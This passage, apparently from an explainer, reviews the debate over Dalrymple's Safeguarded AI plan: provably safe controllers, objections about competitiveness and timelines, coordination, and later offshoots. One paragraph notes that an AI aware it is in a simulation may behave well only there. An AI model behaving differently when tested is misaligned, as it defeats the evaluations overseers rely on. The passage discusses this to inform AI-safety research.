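The supporter thought that advanced AI provers could find much tighter bounds, but accepted that bounding the behaviour of large networks might not be fruitful. The supporter proposed instead that the large model write a small program or policy for the job, with a proof that it is safe. If the model couldn't do that, it would have "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The critic thought that anyone who applied this rule to every potentially dangerous use of AI would almost certainly be unable to compete.

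ARIA's cancelled £18 million award was supposed to address this objection by showing in a simulation that an AI with proven limits could outperform AIs without them. AI has become far better at writing proofs since then. That makes the rule less burdensome for software, but nobody has shown that a provable controller could run a factory as well as an unrestricted one.

Another commenter thought Dalrymple was aiming for "infeasible rigor" and preferred a less precise model and tests in a variety of simulated worlds, which the commenter hoped would give 80% confidence. The tests could show that an AI's good behaviour does not depend on the details of one world. However, an AI that knows it is in a simulation may behave well only there, so the designers have to control what it learns. Dalrymple's checker would work whether or not the AI knew it was in a simulation.

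### Whether there was time

Kolly and Segerie's main technical worry was timing. The plan needs AIs that can turn most of science into a formal model, and they thought such AIs would have to be more capable than AIs that could publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They regarded that lower level of capability as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs. The AIs the plan needs would therefore arrive only after the danger had begun, and the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on.

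Estimates of the plan's chances varied. One commenter thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than six. A backer who had spent more than 20 hours discussing the plan with Dalrymple gave it a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to ever larger language models within a couple of years, and promised to work on it. Dalrymple's own estimate was about 30%, and he said he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan.

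He argued that AI companies could coordinate because they were good at different parts of the architecture. They could share the work, as countries did on the International Space Station, and would not have to put everything into one secret project. But the explainer who reviewed the roadmap two years later concluded that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than it had seemed, for this plan and every other, and that the plan would probably not be ready in time. Ammann has since reached a similar view of the prospects for agreement, and ARIA's current programme no longer depends on agreement.

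A critic of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list thought that completing the list would take five to ten years of effort on at least the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro replied that AIs would do most of the work, so people should concentrate on deciding what to ask them for. The critic agreed about the AIs but worried that people would be slow to change how they write software and to replace physical infrastructure. The formal proofs of 2026 support Omohundro's prediction about the mathematics, but they don't speed up the replacement of infrastructure.

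Kosoy and her colleagues at MIRI also disagreed about how much time was left. She told Petillo that MIRI had turned to public outreach and policy because it thought dangerous AI would arrive before anyone could develop the theory. Kosoy expected dangerous AI to take several decades, and saw regulation as a way to gain more time to develop the theory. AI's progress since that interview makes her estimate look too long, which strengthens MIRI's reason for turning to policy but does not show that people could make a superintelligence safe without the theory.

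### After the plan

Dalrymple stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name in March 2024 but still considered Safeguarded AI an architecture of that type. Other people took up parts of the idea. *Gaia Network*, a December 2023 proposal, accepted most of Dalrymple's views on how to make AI safe and offered a more gradual way to get there. The reviewer who explained the roadmap credited it with inspiring "constructability", which drops formal verification and uses ordinary software engineering to build a capable AI in plain code.

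Kolly and Segerie had also described limits on AIs besides a deadline. An AI could work in only one part of its environment or at one level of detail, and leave complicated perception and movement to smaller systems. It might have to get other policies to agree before it acts, as aircraft use three computers in case one fails. It might also have to respect the boundaries of existing beings. Posts that link to their explanation include "Bounded AI might be viable", from March 2025, and "A Compositional Philosophy of Science for Agent Foundations", from March 2026. The titles reflect its themes of limited AIs and models built from parts, but the links alone don't show that either post continues the plan.

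Dalrymple's own hopes also changed. In December 2022 he feared that AGI would arrive before AIs that people could trust as moral agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview given after he stepped down as programme director, describes his turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. He now saw a path to safety through coalitions of aligned AIs, and had lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%. Someone who expects AIs to be trustworthy has less need for a checker that works on untrustworthy ones. But 5% is 500 times the limit in his example of a safety specification, which allowed a one in 10,000 chance of harming anybody.
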